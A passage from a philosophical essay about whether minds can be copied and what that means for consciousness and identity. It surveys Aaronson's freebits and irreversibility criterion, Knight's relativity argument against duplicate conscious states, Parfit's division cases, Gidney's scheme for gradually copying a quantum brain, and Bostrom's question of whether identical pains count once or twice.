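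The weather is chaotic too, but Aaronson doubts that it is free in his sense. Suppose a forecaster with the best measurements physics allows gives a 23% chance of a storm in Shanghai one day next year. Adding one butterfly could change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23%, which already averages over countless small disturbances. A neuron on the verge of firing might be different, because a single small push could change the probabilities of what the brain does next. But brains contain many other sources of noise, and the same averaging might happen there. Aaronson claims only that it is plausible that it doesn't.

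Several discoveries would count against the proposal:

- Scientists learn to predict people as accurately as they predict comets, or at least to give equally reliable probabilities.
- Physicists find a simple and complete description of the universe's initial state and can use it to answer questions about our own future.
- Microscopic events take too long to affect the firing of neurons. Aaronson would accept a delay of ten seconds but not a year.
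- Those events also have many other large-scale effects, which an observer could measure without touching the brain.
- Every quantum state that influences a decision has a macroscopic determinant.

Whether a brain could be copied depends mainly on whether it has what Aaronson calls a clean digital abstraction layer. This would be a set of large-scale features, such as which neurons connect and how strongly, that contains everything relevant to memory and thought. Microscopic events would affect these features only as noise with known probabilities. If the brain has such a layer, a machine could copy it, and the no-cloning theorem would be irrelevant.

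Aaronson considers a thought experiment about a gerbil the most serious objection to freebits. In it, a deterministic AI converses as well as a person and breaks ties between equally good options by using motion sensors that track a gerbil in a box across the room. If the gerbil's brain amplifies freebits, the AI is free in Aaronson's sense as long as the sensors stay connected. But the gerbil contributes nothing to the AI's intelligence, and freebits in a human brain might be just as irrelevant to thought.

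Aaronson replies that the gerbil is part of the AI's surroundings, because anyone could swap it for another source of noise. But a brain's noise may be impossible to separate from its thinking. A scanner recording finer and finer details might then reach the quantum scale before it had captured everything relevant to thought. Aaronson admits, however, that the smallest relevant details may be many orders of magnitude larger than the scale at which the no-cloning theorem matters. In that case, a copy could preserve everything except the noise.

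### Consciousness and the arrow of time

In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson suggests that a conscious system must take part in the arrow of time. It must keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations into stable, large-scale records through a process that nobody can reverse. He presents this as a necessary condition and does not try to say what else consciousness requires. He admits that he has no convincing argument for the condition from first principles, but finds it attractive because it would resolve many puzzles at once.

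Ordinary computers also have irreversible effects, since they give off heat and constantly interact with their surroundings. Aaronson excludes them because they have a clean digital abstraction layer, which makes any quantum noise part of the environment rather than the system. His proposal therefore requires both irreversibility, which rules out a perfectly isolated quantum computer, and the absence of such a layer, which rules out a laptop.

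Suppose a quantum computer simulates a minute of someone's thoughts by applying a unitary operation U. It can then apply the inverse, U⁻¹, which returns every qubit to its starting state. The simulated person might have had one minute of experience, or the same minute twice, once forwards and once backwards. She might also have had none, because the two operations together change nothing.

Under Aaronson's criterion, she had none. The computer can reverse the simulation only if its qubits do not decohere, because U⁻¹ could not remove information that had leaked into the surroundings. Engineers would have to prevent such leaks with quantum error correction, and if they succeeded, the simulation would never create an irreversible record.

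Aaronson gives a stranger example, based on a scheme for detecting a bomb without setting it off. A quantum computer simulates a person answering a yes-or-no question, but with an amplitude of only 0.01, so the probability that the simulation runs is 0.01², or 1 in 10,000. A hundred repetitions can reveal the answer "yes" even though the total probability that the simulation ran is only about 1 in 100. It is unclear whether the person was conscious in a hundredth of the quantum state, in all of it or not at all. Aaronson's criterion again implies that she was not conscious, because the procedure works only if the simulation is protected from decoherence.

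The criterion is less clear about how long irreversibility has to last. In *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 reply to Penrose, Aaronson considers aliens who surround the solar system with perfect mirrors. All the light leaving the Earth would eventually come back, and in principle someone could use it to reverse everything that had happened here. He answers that our universe seems to be expanding so that most escaping light will pass beyond a horizon and can never be recovered. He accepts that someone might have to wait billions of years to be certain a being met his condition. If cosmologists turned out to be wrong about the expansion, he would abandon the criterion rather than conclude that nobody had ever been conscious.

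Aaronson's proposal makes present experience depend on the distant future. Suppose a simulated person thinks for an hour inside a perfectly sealed box. A random quantum event then determines whether the box opens and its heat escapes into space, or the computer runs the whole hour's computation in reverse. The hour itself is the same in both cases, so it is hard to believe that the person was conscious in only one of them. A reader of Aaronson's talk raised a similar problem, in which a radioactive source controls whether a mirror is in the path of the escaping light.

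A defender could say that information only has to spread through the person's immediate surroundings so widely that it can't be recovered in practice, even if someone with perfect control of the box could gather it again. The criterion would no longer depend on cosmology. But a person in a reversed simulation might then be conscious, so the criterion would not settle one of the main cases Aaronson wanted it to settle.

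### The encrypted brain

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose a client wants a server to add 3 and 5 without learning either number. She adds a secret number to each, 41 to the first and 17 to the second, and sends 44 and 22. The server returns their sum, 66, and she subtracts 58, the sum of her secret numbers, to get 8. This works only for addition, but fully homomorphic encryption, which the computer scientist Craig Gentry discovered, works for any computation.

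Aaronson credits his former student Andy Drucker with applying this idea to minds. In Drucker's version, a computer runs an encrypted simulation of someone's brain, and the only key is in another galaxy. Someone with the key could follow the person's thoughts. To anyone else, the computer seems only to be turning one meaningless string into another, and it is hard to say whether the computer is producing any experience.

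An ordinary digital computer running this simulation, with or without encryption, would not be conscious under Aaronson's criterion, because it has a clean digital abstraction layer. To meet the criterion, the system would have to amplify microscopic fluctuations as part of its own operation. Aaronson points out that we cannot assume these fluctuations would be encrypted, so they would leak information to people without the key.

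Someone might try to avoid the leak by attaching a particle detector to the computer and encrypting each reading before the simulation used it. But the detector would then play the same role as the gerbil, and Aaronson would count it as part of the surroundings. His criterion gives a definite answer about the encrypted brain, but computational functionalists still have to answer the original question of whether a computation can produce experience when nobody nearby could interpret it.

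A reader of the talk objected that a digital simulation of someone interested in consciousness would insist that it was conscious, just as that person does. If the simulation has no experience, the reader argued, then the person's own reasons for saying she is conscious have nothing to do with whether she is. Aaronson replied that a simple chatbot can make the same claim, and that anyone with a second copy of the simulation's code could expose it as a machine by reproducing all its answers. Another reader, Mitchell Porter, compared the simulation to a smoke machine, which can imitate a burning building without showing that real smoke has nothing to do with fire.

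However, a smoke machine works very differently from a fire, while a faithful simulation would reproduce each step from question to answer, at least at the level of neurons. If the simulation had no experience, any effect of experience on what people say would have to come from the microscopic details it left out.

### Belrose's argument without quantum theory

In *AIs are not people* (2026), Taylor Belrose, a former researcher in AI interpretability (the study of how AI systems work internally), argues for the stronger conclusion that no AI can ever be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Belrose reasons that AIs are abstract software that people can copy, reset and repeat without limit, and that computers are built to be controllable and predictable. Organisms, by contrast, organise themselves, and they learn and forget in ways that nobody can reverse.

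This resembles Aaronson's view, but Belrose's argument in the essay's summary and introduction does not use quantum theory. It therefore lacks the physical principle that Aaronson thinks such a view needs, and our inability to back up a person may reflect only the limits of current technology.

Belrose also rejects two principles held by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, that a being's moral status does not depend on how it came to exist and that it does not depend on what the being is made of. A counterfeit banknote differs from a real one because of where it came from, and a hallucination differs from a perception for the same reason. But a hallucination is still an experience, so the example shows that history can determine whether an experience is accurate, not that it determines whether an experience occurs.

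Belrose remarks that nobody builds bridges out of breadsticks. Computational functionalists can agree that some materials are unsuitable for some purposes. The disagreement is about whether silicon is unsuitable for consciousness, and the example does not settle that.

Belrose also worries about what would follow if people accepted that AIs are conscious. AIs can reproduce as easily as copying a file and may need fewer resources than humans, so replacing humanity with them might come to seem right. This is a reason to be careful about giving AIs rights, but it is not evidence that they feel nothing. Aaronson conceded the same point about his own puzzles.

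### Copyable minds would still exist

Even if nobody can copy a human brain, engineers may build other minds that anyone can copy, and Aaronson does not deny this. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* he says freebits would not prevent a digital computer from passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. They might not even prevent a digital imitation of a particular person from fooling her friends and relatives for decades.

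Some of the puzzles concern rational choice and do not depend on experience, so they would remain even if Aaronson replied that such systems are not conscious and that it therefore does not matter which copy is which. An AI that may be one of a thousand copies still needs a policy for betting on the experimenter's coin. Aaronson asks how an AI should respond to a threat like the one Dr. Evil received, but involving a thousand copies of its code. He notes that the AI will do whatever its code specifies, but that this does not tell us what it should do. Its designers would face that question even if no human could be copied.

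Newcomb's paradox does not require an exact copy either. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice someone makes. People who open only the first box receive $1,000,000 × p on average, and people who open both receive $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p). The first group does better whenever p is greater than 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss would therefore be enough to create the puzzle, and it would not need to contain anything like a copy of the person. Aaronson's reason for opening only one box would then not apply.

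Aaronson (2016), in *The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition*, accepts that future nanorobots could make extremely realistic copies of people, but speculates that the copies might lack something necessary for a person's subjective experience to transfer to them. One objection is that a person's brain changes constantly without making her someone else. In his 2014 talk, Aaronson answers that a single chain of causes connects her earlier and later selves, and that they can never meet. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes identity depend on the chain of causes rather than on an exact match between quantum states. It also leaves open whether the copy would have experiences of its own.

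### Uniqueness, value and experience

Aaronson's criterion depends on whether anyone could copy a system, not on whether copies exist. It therefore doesn't imply that someone could make an AI conscious by deleting all its backups. That result would be absurd, because deleting the backups changes nothing about the program that is still running.

Aaronson's moral views do depend on whether copies exist. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* he opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except perhaps by their owner. On this view, deleting one of several copies of a simulated person would be like damaging property, but deleting the last copy would be murder, whether or not the person was conscious. This works well as an account of value, since the last surviving copy of a book becomes more precious when the others burn, even though the copy itself hasn't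 changed. By 2016 Aaronson accepted that deleting even the last copy of an AI might not be murder if the AI had no experience, but he said he would keep it to be safe.

*The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk Aaronson gave in February 2024 while working on AI safety at OpenAI, is also mainly about value. He says he has never wanted to frame an AI's picture, because he could always generate a thousand others just as good. A human artist commits to one work and has a limited life to make it. He still considers it an open question whether the brain has a clean digital abstraction layer, and says that its noise might conceivably matter to consciousness. He suggests training AIs to respect and defer to intelligent beings that nobody can copy, because such beings get only one chance.

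Aaronson adds that nobody can refute the idea that unknown quantum states give humans free will and sentience, whereas we can refute it for digital AIs. This only weakly supports a link with experience, because rocks and puddles also contain unknown quantum states. His policy makes more sense as a way to protect irreplaceable things.

Regarding uniqueness as a matter of value does not settle how to treat a copyable AI that might suffer. Aaronson suggested in 2014 that torturing a fully reversible system might not be wrong, since someone could restore it from a backup or run the torture backwards. These remedies are very different, because restoring an ordinary computer from a backup replaces its memory, but the heat and light it gave off during the torture continue to spread. Aaronson told a reader that suffering on a destroyed planet would still have been real, because faint traces of it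 would survive in escaping light. By the same reasoning, restoring the AI would not undo anything it had felt, just as a patient who forgets a painful operation still felt the pain.

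## Could the same conscious state exist twice?

Aaronson treats whether a mind could be copied as an empirical question, but Andrew Knight thinks logic can settle it. In his 2025 paper on relativity, Knight argues that a conscious person cannot exist in two places, and that this counts against the possibility of uploading, resetting or otherwise duplicating a mind.

### Alice in two places

Knight starts from three assumptions, which he calls Supervenience, Identity and Copiability:

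1. A conscious state C₁ depends on some physical state S₁, and anything in state S₁ produces C₁.
2. C₁ is the state of a particular person. If S₁ develops into a later state S₂ that produces C₂, then C₂ belongs to the same person.
3. Someone can produce S₁ again elsewhere without interfering with how other instances of it develop.

He leaves open what S₁ is. It could be a pattern of connections between cells, a whole brain or something larger.

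Suppose a machine scans Alice and takes her body apart, and two distant stations each build a new body in state S₁. The stations are too far apart for even a light signal to pass between them during the thought experiment. Both bodies start with their eyes shut and face in opposite directions, so they see different things when they open their eyes. By Knight's assumptions, each of them is Alice, so it is unclear what Alice sees.

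Knight considers three answers. The first is that Alice sees neither view, but if there had been only one station, she would have woken there, and nothing at the other station can reach her to prevent it. The second is that she sees both. That experience would depend on events at both stations, but the physical state at each station is already enough to determine the experience there. The third is that she sees only one, but then something would have to determine which one. The rule cannot be that the first body to wake is Alice, because in special relativity observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two such distant events came first. Knight concludes that the three assumptions cannot all be true.

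He finds the same problem when one station builds its Alice long after the other. Both wake in state C₁, with the same feeling that it is "now". If Alice experienced both lives together, or if the later body could take over her identity, what she felt in the earlier body would depend on the future, and she could not have any experience until no one could copy her again.

Knight accepts that Identity might be the false assumption. He keeps the assumption because he thinks everyday experience confirms it, as when he decides to eat an apple and then finds himself tasting one. He also argues that a scientist who did not expect to remain the same person throughout an experiment would have no reason to trust the result. He adds that if people have no lasting identity, there would be no lasting "him" to upload.

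The argument does not use quantum mechanics. Knight mentions the no-cloning theorem only as one possible explanation of why S₁ cannot be copied. Another is that S₁ might include particles too far away to reach.

### From the same state to the same person

Knight's argument works only if both bodies are the same Alice. That claim depends on the first assumption, because the second concerns only one body over time. Knight reads the first assumption to mean that S₁ produces Alice's own experience, not just one exactly like hers. He defends this reading in his 2019 paper, arguing that if two identical physical states could produce different people, the difference between those people would have to be non-physical.

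Two new pennies can have exactly the same makeup and still be two pennies, because they differ in position and history, which are physical. A perfect forgery of an El Greco has the same colours as the original but a different painter. Being a particular person might similarly depend on more than a body's present state.

Philosophers distinguish a type from its instances. A song is a type, and two orchestras can perform it at the same time. Their performances are separate instances, so one can speed up while the other slows down. If C₁ is a type of experience, the two stations produce two instances of it, and each can continue differently.

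Knight anticipates this reply and says it supports him. If being Alice requires being one particular physical object, then nobody can copy a state that belongs to Alice. That is true, but it means only that a copy of Alice is not Alice. The copy could still have experiences exactly like hers, and software could still be conscious. Knight allows that an AI might be conscious but lack a lasting identity. His argument doesn't show that it would lack one, because each running copy of a program could have its own identity, as identical twins do.

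Knight may have assumed what he set out to prove. In *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, Knight (2020) stipulates that two people cannot experience the same conscious state. If every body in state S₁ produces Alice's conscious state, then every such body must be Alice, so it is already a contradiction for two of them to have different futures. Relativity adds little beyond ruling out some ways of choosing between the bodies. Knight says his analysis does not strictly depend on it, and two copies in neighbouring rooms would raise the same problem.

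The argument is not formally circular, because the impossibility of copying is not among its assumptions. But someone who thinks copying is possible has no reason to accept that every body in state S₁ is the same person, and Knight's evidence does not provide one. Nobody who decided to eat an apple has ever had two successors, so everyday experience cannot show what would happen if someone did. Both copies would also remember deciding to eat the apple and then find themselves tasting one. In science, long experiments already pass from one scientist to another, who relies on the records.

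### Dividing a person

The philosopher Derek Parfit spent much of his career on cases like Alice's. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, he recalls that split-brain patients drew him into philosophy. Tests on these patients rely on the fact that each hemisphere controls one arm and sees one half of the visual field.

A set of puzzles from the University of Notre Dame quotes Parfit's case "My Division", in which his body and his two brothers' brains are injured beyond saving. Surgeons divide his brain and transplant one half into each brother's body. Each survivor believes he is Parfit and seems to remember Parfit's life.

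A person who divides into two cannot be identical to both of the resulting people, because they are different people. But Parfit (1993) argued that what matters in survival, unlike identity, can hold between one person and more than one other. In *What Matters in Survival*, Uzquiano explains that Parfit wanted us to value psychological continuity and connectedness, which normally accompany identity but can occur without it. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), Parfit preferred the view that the question of identity has no answer in cases of division. On this view, two people will continue Alice's life, and there is no further fact about which of them she will be.

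David Lewis instead held that there were two people all along, who shared everything until they separated. Parfit explains in a reply that Lewis would still count them as one person before they separated, because they are the same up to that time. On this view, each of Alice's two streams belongs to a single person from beginning to end. Knight would have to give up only the idea that one conscious state can belong to just one person.

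Knight dismisses cases like Parfit's as circular because they assume what he is trying to disprove, that someone can copy a brain or a conscious state. But the surgeons in My Division move two existing halves of a brain without copying anything, and the story assumes only that either half would be enough for survival. Knight's own argument also begins by supposing that copies exist, and tries to derive a contradiction from that. His opponents can answer it by describing the same situation without contradiction, as both Parfit and Lewis do.

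Knight is more persuasive about what people care about. He imagines a travel agent who offers a week in Tahiti for $10,000. For $6,000, an exact copy of the customer will go instead while she lies under anaesthetic, and for $2,000 the agent will send a good likeness. Knight says that any customer would ask what she herself would experience. Meeker (2019) opened an online discussion of an earlier version of this argument under the title *Why Consciousness Cannot Be Algorithmic*. In that discussion, Stathis Papaioannou replied that Knight cannot imagine a person expecting to become one or other of their copies. A customer could be unsure where she would wake up even if she knew that both places would contain someone who remembered being her.

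Knight's 2020 paper tests this with a thought experiment about a believer in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a measurement happens to some version of the observer. The believer is about to measure a system in the state √0.99|A⟩ + √0.01|B⟩, and outcome A will cause him intense pain. Knight suspects that the believer would be afraid for himself, whatever he says about identity. No doubt he would be, but Parfit could also advise him to be afraid, because someone who continues his life in every way that matters will be in pain. The fear therefore does not show that he can have only one successor.

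### Conscious states with unique histories

Knight argued in 2019 that a newly made brain could not be in the right conscious state because it would have the wrong history. Knight did not derive a contradiction from the existence of two copies.

Knight reasons that a quantum measurement leaves a lasting physical record, so two different outcomes can never lead to the same physical state. He extends this to conscious states with the example of a random error in a tax office's computer, which sends a taxpayer either a $1,000 refund or a demand for $1,000. Once the taxpayer opens the envelope, his two possible lives separate, and Knight doubts that they could ever lead to the same conscious state. According to his Unique History Theorem, a conscious state determines the whole stream of experience that led to it from an earlier conscious state, except over very short periods.

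Knight also imagines a gambler who wants a machine to create, before the draw, the conscious state he will be in if he wins. The man it made would seem to remember his six numbers coming up, as a real winner would, but the draw would not have happened. The two men would have different histories, but Knight has to show that they would also have different experiences, and a false memory can feel just like a true one.

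The physical part of the argument works best for an isolated system, and a brain is not isolated. Suppose a qubit is in state |0⟩ or |1⟩, depending on an earlier measurement, and then swaps states with a second qubit in its surroundings that is in state |0⟩. The first qubit is now in state |0⟩ either way, and the surroundings hold the record of the measurement. A brain might lose traces of its past in a similar way. Knight admits he has not shown that such a loss would violate physics. He also accepts that his view makes experience depend on matter far outside the brain. He says a carpenter can experience watching a digger level a building site only if real earth has moved.

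In *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, Knight (2025) tries to measure this dependence on history. Red wine tastes surprising to someone who was drinking white a moment ago, so her experience depends on more than the wine in her mouth. Knight estimates that specifying each distinguishable moment of sensation takes 200,000 bits. He argues that a conscious state requires this much for every earlier moment, which over a lifetime is more than a brain can store. But something can depend on a whole series without containing it. The balance of a savings account is a single number, even though it depends, because of interest, on the size and order of every deposit.

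### Using no-cloning to prevent the puzzles

The physicists Rodolfo Gambini and Jorge Pullin think that the no-cloning theorem prevents Parfit's puzzles from arising. In *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025), they propose that quantum states and events have an inner aspect, which becomes consciousness when organised in the right way. In their view, a conscious subject is an entangled quantum system that interacts with the brain's neurons. The subject perceives something when an event in the brain puts this system into a new state, and acts when the system causes an event in the brain, such as the firing of neurons.

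They say that two physical conditions are enough for someone to remain the same person. The organisation of her later brain must have developed from that of her earlier brain, and the history of her entangled system must include all its earlier states, with every change of state matching an event in the brain. She does not have to keep the same matter, so she could survive teleportation into a body made of different atoms.

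If a teleporter left the original person behind, there would be two people, each identical to the person who stepped in but not to each other, which is impossible. Gambini and Pullin reply that teleporting a quantum state always destroys the original. They give a similar answer to My Division. If the entangled system is in one half of the brain, only the survivor who receives that half is the original person. If it extends across both halves, the operation destroys the system and neither survivor is the original person.

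If people have quantum systems of this kind, the answer about teleportation follows from the no-cloning theorem, but the answer about division does not. Cutting a system in two does not copy it, and entangled particles can remain entangled when far apart. Surgery would probably cause decoherence, but if surgeons somehow avoided it, the two halves would still form one entangled system. By Gambini and Pullin's account, there would then be a single subject with two bodies. If the operation did destroy the system, both survivors would still have Parfit's memories and character, and he could say that this was what he had cared about all along.

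### Would inexact copies bring the puzzles back?

In another of Parfit's cases in the University of Notre Dame collection, a scanner sends his blueprint to Mars without destroying his body. The scanner damages his heart, and he learns that he will probably die within days. His replica on Mars is healthy, and the two can talk. Parfit has to decide how much comfort to take from the replica's survival. The question arises even if the replica differs from him in countless microscopic details.

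Gambini and Pullin can say that the replica is not Parfit because it lacks his quantum history. But a machine like Bužek and Hillery's makes two equally good imperfect copies and leaves no original. If someone used it on the quantum system of a conscious subject, the two results would be equally good candidates for being that person. Gambini and Pullin could reply that neither is that person, which is plausible for a large entangled system because the fidelity of the copies would be close to 1/2. They would then have to say how much disturbance a person can survive, since ordinary life disturbs quantum states too. A strict limit might mean that people do not survive from one moment to the next, while a loose one might count both copies as the original person.

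Inexact copies are also a problem for Knight's argument. He allows that many different physical states might produce the same conscious state, so a copier would need to produce only one of them. That would be physically possible if experience depends only on which neurons fire, yet Knight's argument would still imply that nobody could make the copy. It is more likely that one of his assumptions about identity is wrong than that a physically possible copy is logically impossible.

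### Copying a quantum brain by waiting

In *Information and brain*, Kycia (2021) assumes that a computer can simulate the brain's processing, even if that processing is quantum. Whether anyone can copy the brain then depends on how it stores information, since the no-cloning theorem prevents copying only if that storage is quantum.

The computer scientist Craig Gidney argues that even a quantum store might not be safe. In *Gradually Copying a Quantum Brain*, Gidney (2016) reasons that a qubit can matter to who someone is only if it eventually affects what she does, and that when it does so it gives something away. His method has four steps:

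1. Move the brain's qubits into a quantum computer. The no-cloning theorem allows this because the brain loses them.
2. On an ordinary computer, keep a density matrix that represents what the operator knows about the qubits. At first she knows nothing.
3. Run the brain as normal. Whenever it performs an operation on its qubits, apply the same operation to the matrix. Whenever it measures one, update the matrix with the result.
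4. When the matrix is close to a pure state, use it as a recipe for making copies.

The operator makes no measurements of her own, so she does not disturb the brain's normal activity.

In *Eve's Quantum Clone Computer*, Gidney (2016) gives small examples in which Alice stores qubits on Eve's computer. Alice's first measurement of a single qubit reveals its new state. If the result is 0, the qubit is now |0⟩, and Eve can prepare as many more as she likes. This does not violate the no-cloning theorem, because Eve copies the known state left by the measurement, and the original unknown state no longer exists.

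With two qubits, Alice can try to hide one of them. Suppose it is in the state x|0⟩ + y|1⟩. She applies a CNOT to it and a blank second qubit, which gives x|00⟩ + y|11⟩. She then rotates the second qubit to disguise its value, measures it, resets it to |0⟩ and repeats the whole process. Let k be the probability that the rotation leaves the second qubit's value unchanged. After a result of 0, the probabilities of |0⟩ and |1⟩ for the hidden qubit are in the ratio

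k|x|² : (1 − k)|y|².

Each 0 therefore multiplies the odds in favour of |0⟩ by k/(1 − k), and each 1 divides them by the same factor. Gidney simulates a rotation of 75 degrees, which makes k about 0.63 and the factor about 1.7. If Eve starts with even odds and sees ten more 0s than 1s, the odds become about 200 to 1. Each result also changes the hidden qubit. Once it leans towards |0⟩, a result of 0 is more likely, and each 0 makes it lean further. It almost certainly ends up very close to either |0⟩ or |1⟩, and Eve can tell which from her records.

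Gidney also programmed a four-qubit example. Alice added random noise and kept one qubit two steps away from any informative measurement, but Eve still obtained a good copy.

The method can fail. If k is 1/2, the factor is 1, and Eve learns nothing about the hidden qubit because it doesn't influence the results. Gidney suggests that anything still unmeasured after a month probably has little effect on who someone is. This is reasonable if being the same person depends on how one thinks and behaves. Georgiev could object that Eve might miss the part of experience that nobody can report.

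It also fails if the brain keeps becoming entangled with things outside the computer. Gidney imagines people whose brains exchange thousands of entangled pairs whenever they meet, which they later use to prove their identities. Eve cannot copy half of an entangled pair, so she can never fully copy the brain unless the other brains are in her computer too. A steady supply of Aaronson's freebits might also protect a brain from being copied, since each would bring in a new unknown state.

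Size is another obstacle, because the density matrix for 40 qubits has 2⁸⁰ entries, or about 10²⁴. For larger systems the task is hopeless in practice, unless Eve can divide the qubits into groups of about 30 and track each group separately. But this limit on computing power is weaker protection than a law of physics.

Gidney also assumes that Eve could find all the relevant qubits in living tissue, move them without damage, and know every operation the brain performs on them. In an ordinary brain, decoherence would spread the results of any measurements through warm tissue, where nobody could collect them. His argument therefore shows that quantum information alone does not make a brain permanently uncopyable, but not that anyone could copy a real brain. Eve cannot recover the state the brain was in when she started, but a copy of its later state is enough to raise all of Parfit's questions.

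### Two pains or one?

Suppose two brains are in exactly the same state of severe pain. Bostrom asks whether there are two pains or one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. This question is separate from how many people there are, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share one.

Knight's argument depends on something like Unification. He treats the two Alices as sharing one experience until they open their eyes, and then cannot explain how it continues in two directions. If Duplication is true, there were two experiences from the start, and each continues.

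Bostrom defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, so pain would be no reason to avoid doing it. The universe may be infinite, in which case every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already. Under Unification, torturing someone would then create no new pain, which Bostrom rejects as absurd.

He makes a similar argument about evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure 3.1 degrees by mistake, but far more will measure 2.7. Under Unification, each precise type of experience occurs only once, however many brains have it. There would be about as many experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, so our reading would be weak evidence of the true temperature.

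These arguments show how much we would have to give up if Unification were true, but not that it is false. Bostrom's point about distance is more direct. Under Unification, someone's brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that exists nowhere else, and stop at 10:34 because a brain in a distant galaxy has already been in its next state. Knight also relies on the idea that distant events cannot affect what a brain experiences, but Bostrom uses it to support the view that each copy has its own experience.

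The two answers give copies different moral weight. Under Duplication, running a thousand copies of a suffering mind causes a thousand times as much suffering as running one, and stopping any copy reduces the total. Under Unification, the other 999 copies add no suffering as long as their experiences match exactly. A torturer could then avoid causing extra pain by keeping the copies' experiences identical, whereas showing each copy a slightly different colour would create many more painful experiences.

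If experience depended on the brain's exact quantum state, nobody could deliberately create an exact duplicate of an existing mind, so whether two identical states count as one experience or two would rarely matter in practice. It could still matter in an infinite universe, where the same state might arise twice by chance.

Duplication also raises the question of when one experience becomes two. Bostrom assumes that a computer can be conscious and imagines splitting every wire and component of one lengthwise. An imaginary line down the middle changes nothing, but once there is insulation along that line, each half could respond to different inputs without affecting the other, so he concludes that there are now two streams of experience. If the insulation is imperfect, or the components follow their rules only with a certain probability, he argues that there may be a fractional amount of experience,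 such as 0.85 of a stream. There would be less of the experience, though it would not feel any fainter. A pain in such a machine might matter less than the same pain in a reliable one, and Bostrom thinks that future technology could make such fractions ethically important.

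## Theories that tie experience to a point of view or reference frame

Even if two people were in exactly the same pain, each would call only one of the pains "mine". Several theories start from this fact that an experience belongs to a point of view. They make three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Experience seems private because people think about it with concepts that refer only to states of their own minds.
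- Whether something has experience depends on who is observing it, as velocity does.
- A conscious system must physically contain a reference frame, such as an internal clock or a sense of direction.

A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. The claim about concepts is compatible with experience being an ordinary physical process, and the claim about observers concerns what kind of property consciousness is. Only the claim about physical frames constrains how a conscious system must be built.

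### Concepts that work only inside one mind

In *Virtual machines and consciousness* (2003), Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley explain the privacy of experience by describing how a robot might come to believe in it. *The meta-problem and the transfer of knowledge between theories of consciousness* (Kvassay, 2019) summarises their design. One layer of the robot's software reacts to its surroundings, another compares possible plans, and another monitors the planning and interrupts it when it gets stuck.

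The monitoring layer sorts the robot's internal states into types that it develops itself. Suppose robot A develops a concept C for the type of state it is usually in when it looks at a ripe tomato. C's meaning depends entirely on A's other concepts and on the internal sensors that apply them. Sloman and Chrisley call such concepts causally indexical, because what they refer to depends on the mechanism using them, much as what "here" refers to depends on where the speaker is.

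Robots A and B can both learn the public word "red" by looking at the same tomatoes. But A's internal sensors classify only A's states, so Sloman and Chrisley say it makes no sense for A to ask whether B has experiences of type C, even if the two robots have the same design and identical histories. An engineer could read every bit in both machines, so the privacy does not come from hidden information.

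Sloman and Chrisley think the question "Is your red the same as mine?" is grammatical nonsense, like asking whether two locations are the same when they belong to frames moving relative to each other. Suppose a passenger puts a cup on a table in a train travelling at 100 kilometres per hour. An hour later, the cup is in the same place relative to the train but has moved 100 kilometres relative to the track. Nobody can say whether it is in the same place without choosing a frame.

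However, anyone who knows the train's speed v can convert a position x′ in the train into a position x along the track, using x = x′ + vt. Somewhat like this conversion, Sloman and Chrisley allow A to ask whether B has an experience that is related to B as C is related to A. For two robots with the same design and history, the answer would presumably be yes. An exact copy of A's software would then have a state corresponding to each of A's states, even if it makes no sense to call the two states the same.

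Sloman and Chrisley conclude that some robots with this design "will discover qualia and be puzzled about them". The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that there are no qualia, because nothing is private, ineffable and immediately known in the way qualia are supposed to be. Chrisley and Sloman (2016) reply that qualia might exist without being as they seem.

Their account explains why a robot would say it had private experiences, but it is less clear that the robot would have any. Kvassay thinks the design would produce only "proto-qualia", which become real qualia in the presence of some irreducible form of consciousness. He still believes intelligent machines could have real qualia.

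### Labels that nobody can match

Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, gives a mathematical account of the privacy of experience that does not depend on where the privacy comes from. Two people looking at a clear sky can check that they both call it blue, that the same wavelengths reach their eyes and that similar groups of neurons are active. They cannot tell from any of this whether the sky looks the same to both of them. Kleiner calls an aspect of experience non-collatable if there is no reasonable way to establish whether two people share it, and he defines qualia as all non-collatable aspects of experience.

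A person can recognise a quale she has had before, so she can give it a label. She can also tell other people how her qualia are related, for example that one shade looks more like a second than a third. Kleiner represents experience as a set of labels with these relations between them. Other people have access only to the relations, so they cannot tell two labels apart if swapping them, perhaps along with other labels, would leave every relation unchanged.

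Suppose someone labels three shades a, b and c. Shade b looks equally similar to the other two, which look less similar to each other. Exchanging a and c preserves these relations, so someone else can work out which shade is b but not which of the others is a. If everyone can agree that c is brighter than a, exchanging them no longer preserves every relation, and all three shades can be identified. With six hues spaced evenly around a circle, 12 rearrangements preserve the distances between them. These include ways to move any hue to any other's position, so the distances identify none of them.

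Kleiner proves that any theory relating experiences to physical states must therefore still hold when someone rearranges the labels in a way that preserves their relations, possibly with a matching change in the physical states. He compares this symmetry to the one in general relativity, whose equations still hold when the coordinates change.

This problem is harder than telling a stranger which hand is his left, which Alice could do by sending him a glove. If she sent him a red card, he would see it and give it his own label, but he still wouldn't know how it looked to her. The symmetry limits only what people can find out about each other's experience, not how many systems could have the same experience. Kleiner takes no position on whether the privacy is fundamental or results from the way a system is designed.

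### Consciousness relative to an observer

In *A Relativistic Theory of Consciousness* (2022), the physicist Nir Lahav and the philosopher Zachariah Neemeh argue that consciousness is relative to a frame of reference, as motion is. A passenger on a smoothly moving train can treat herself as being at rest and the platform as moving, while someone on the platform can do the opposite, and neither is wrong. In their theory, when Alice tastes a cake, she has an experience relative to her own frame, but relative to Bob, who is examining her brain, there are only patterns of neural activity.

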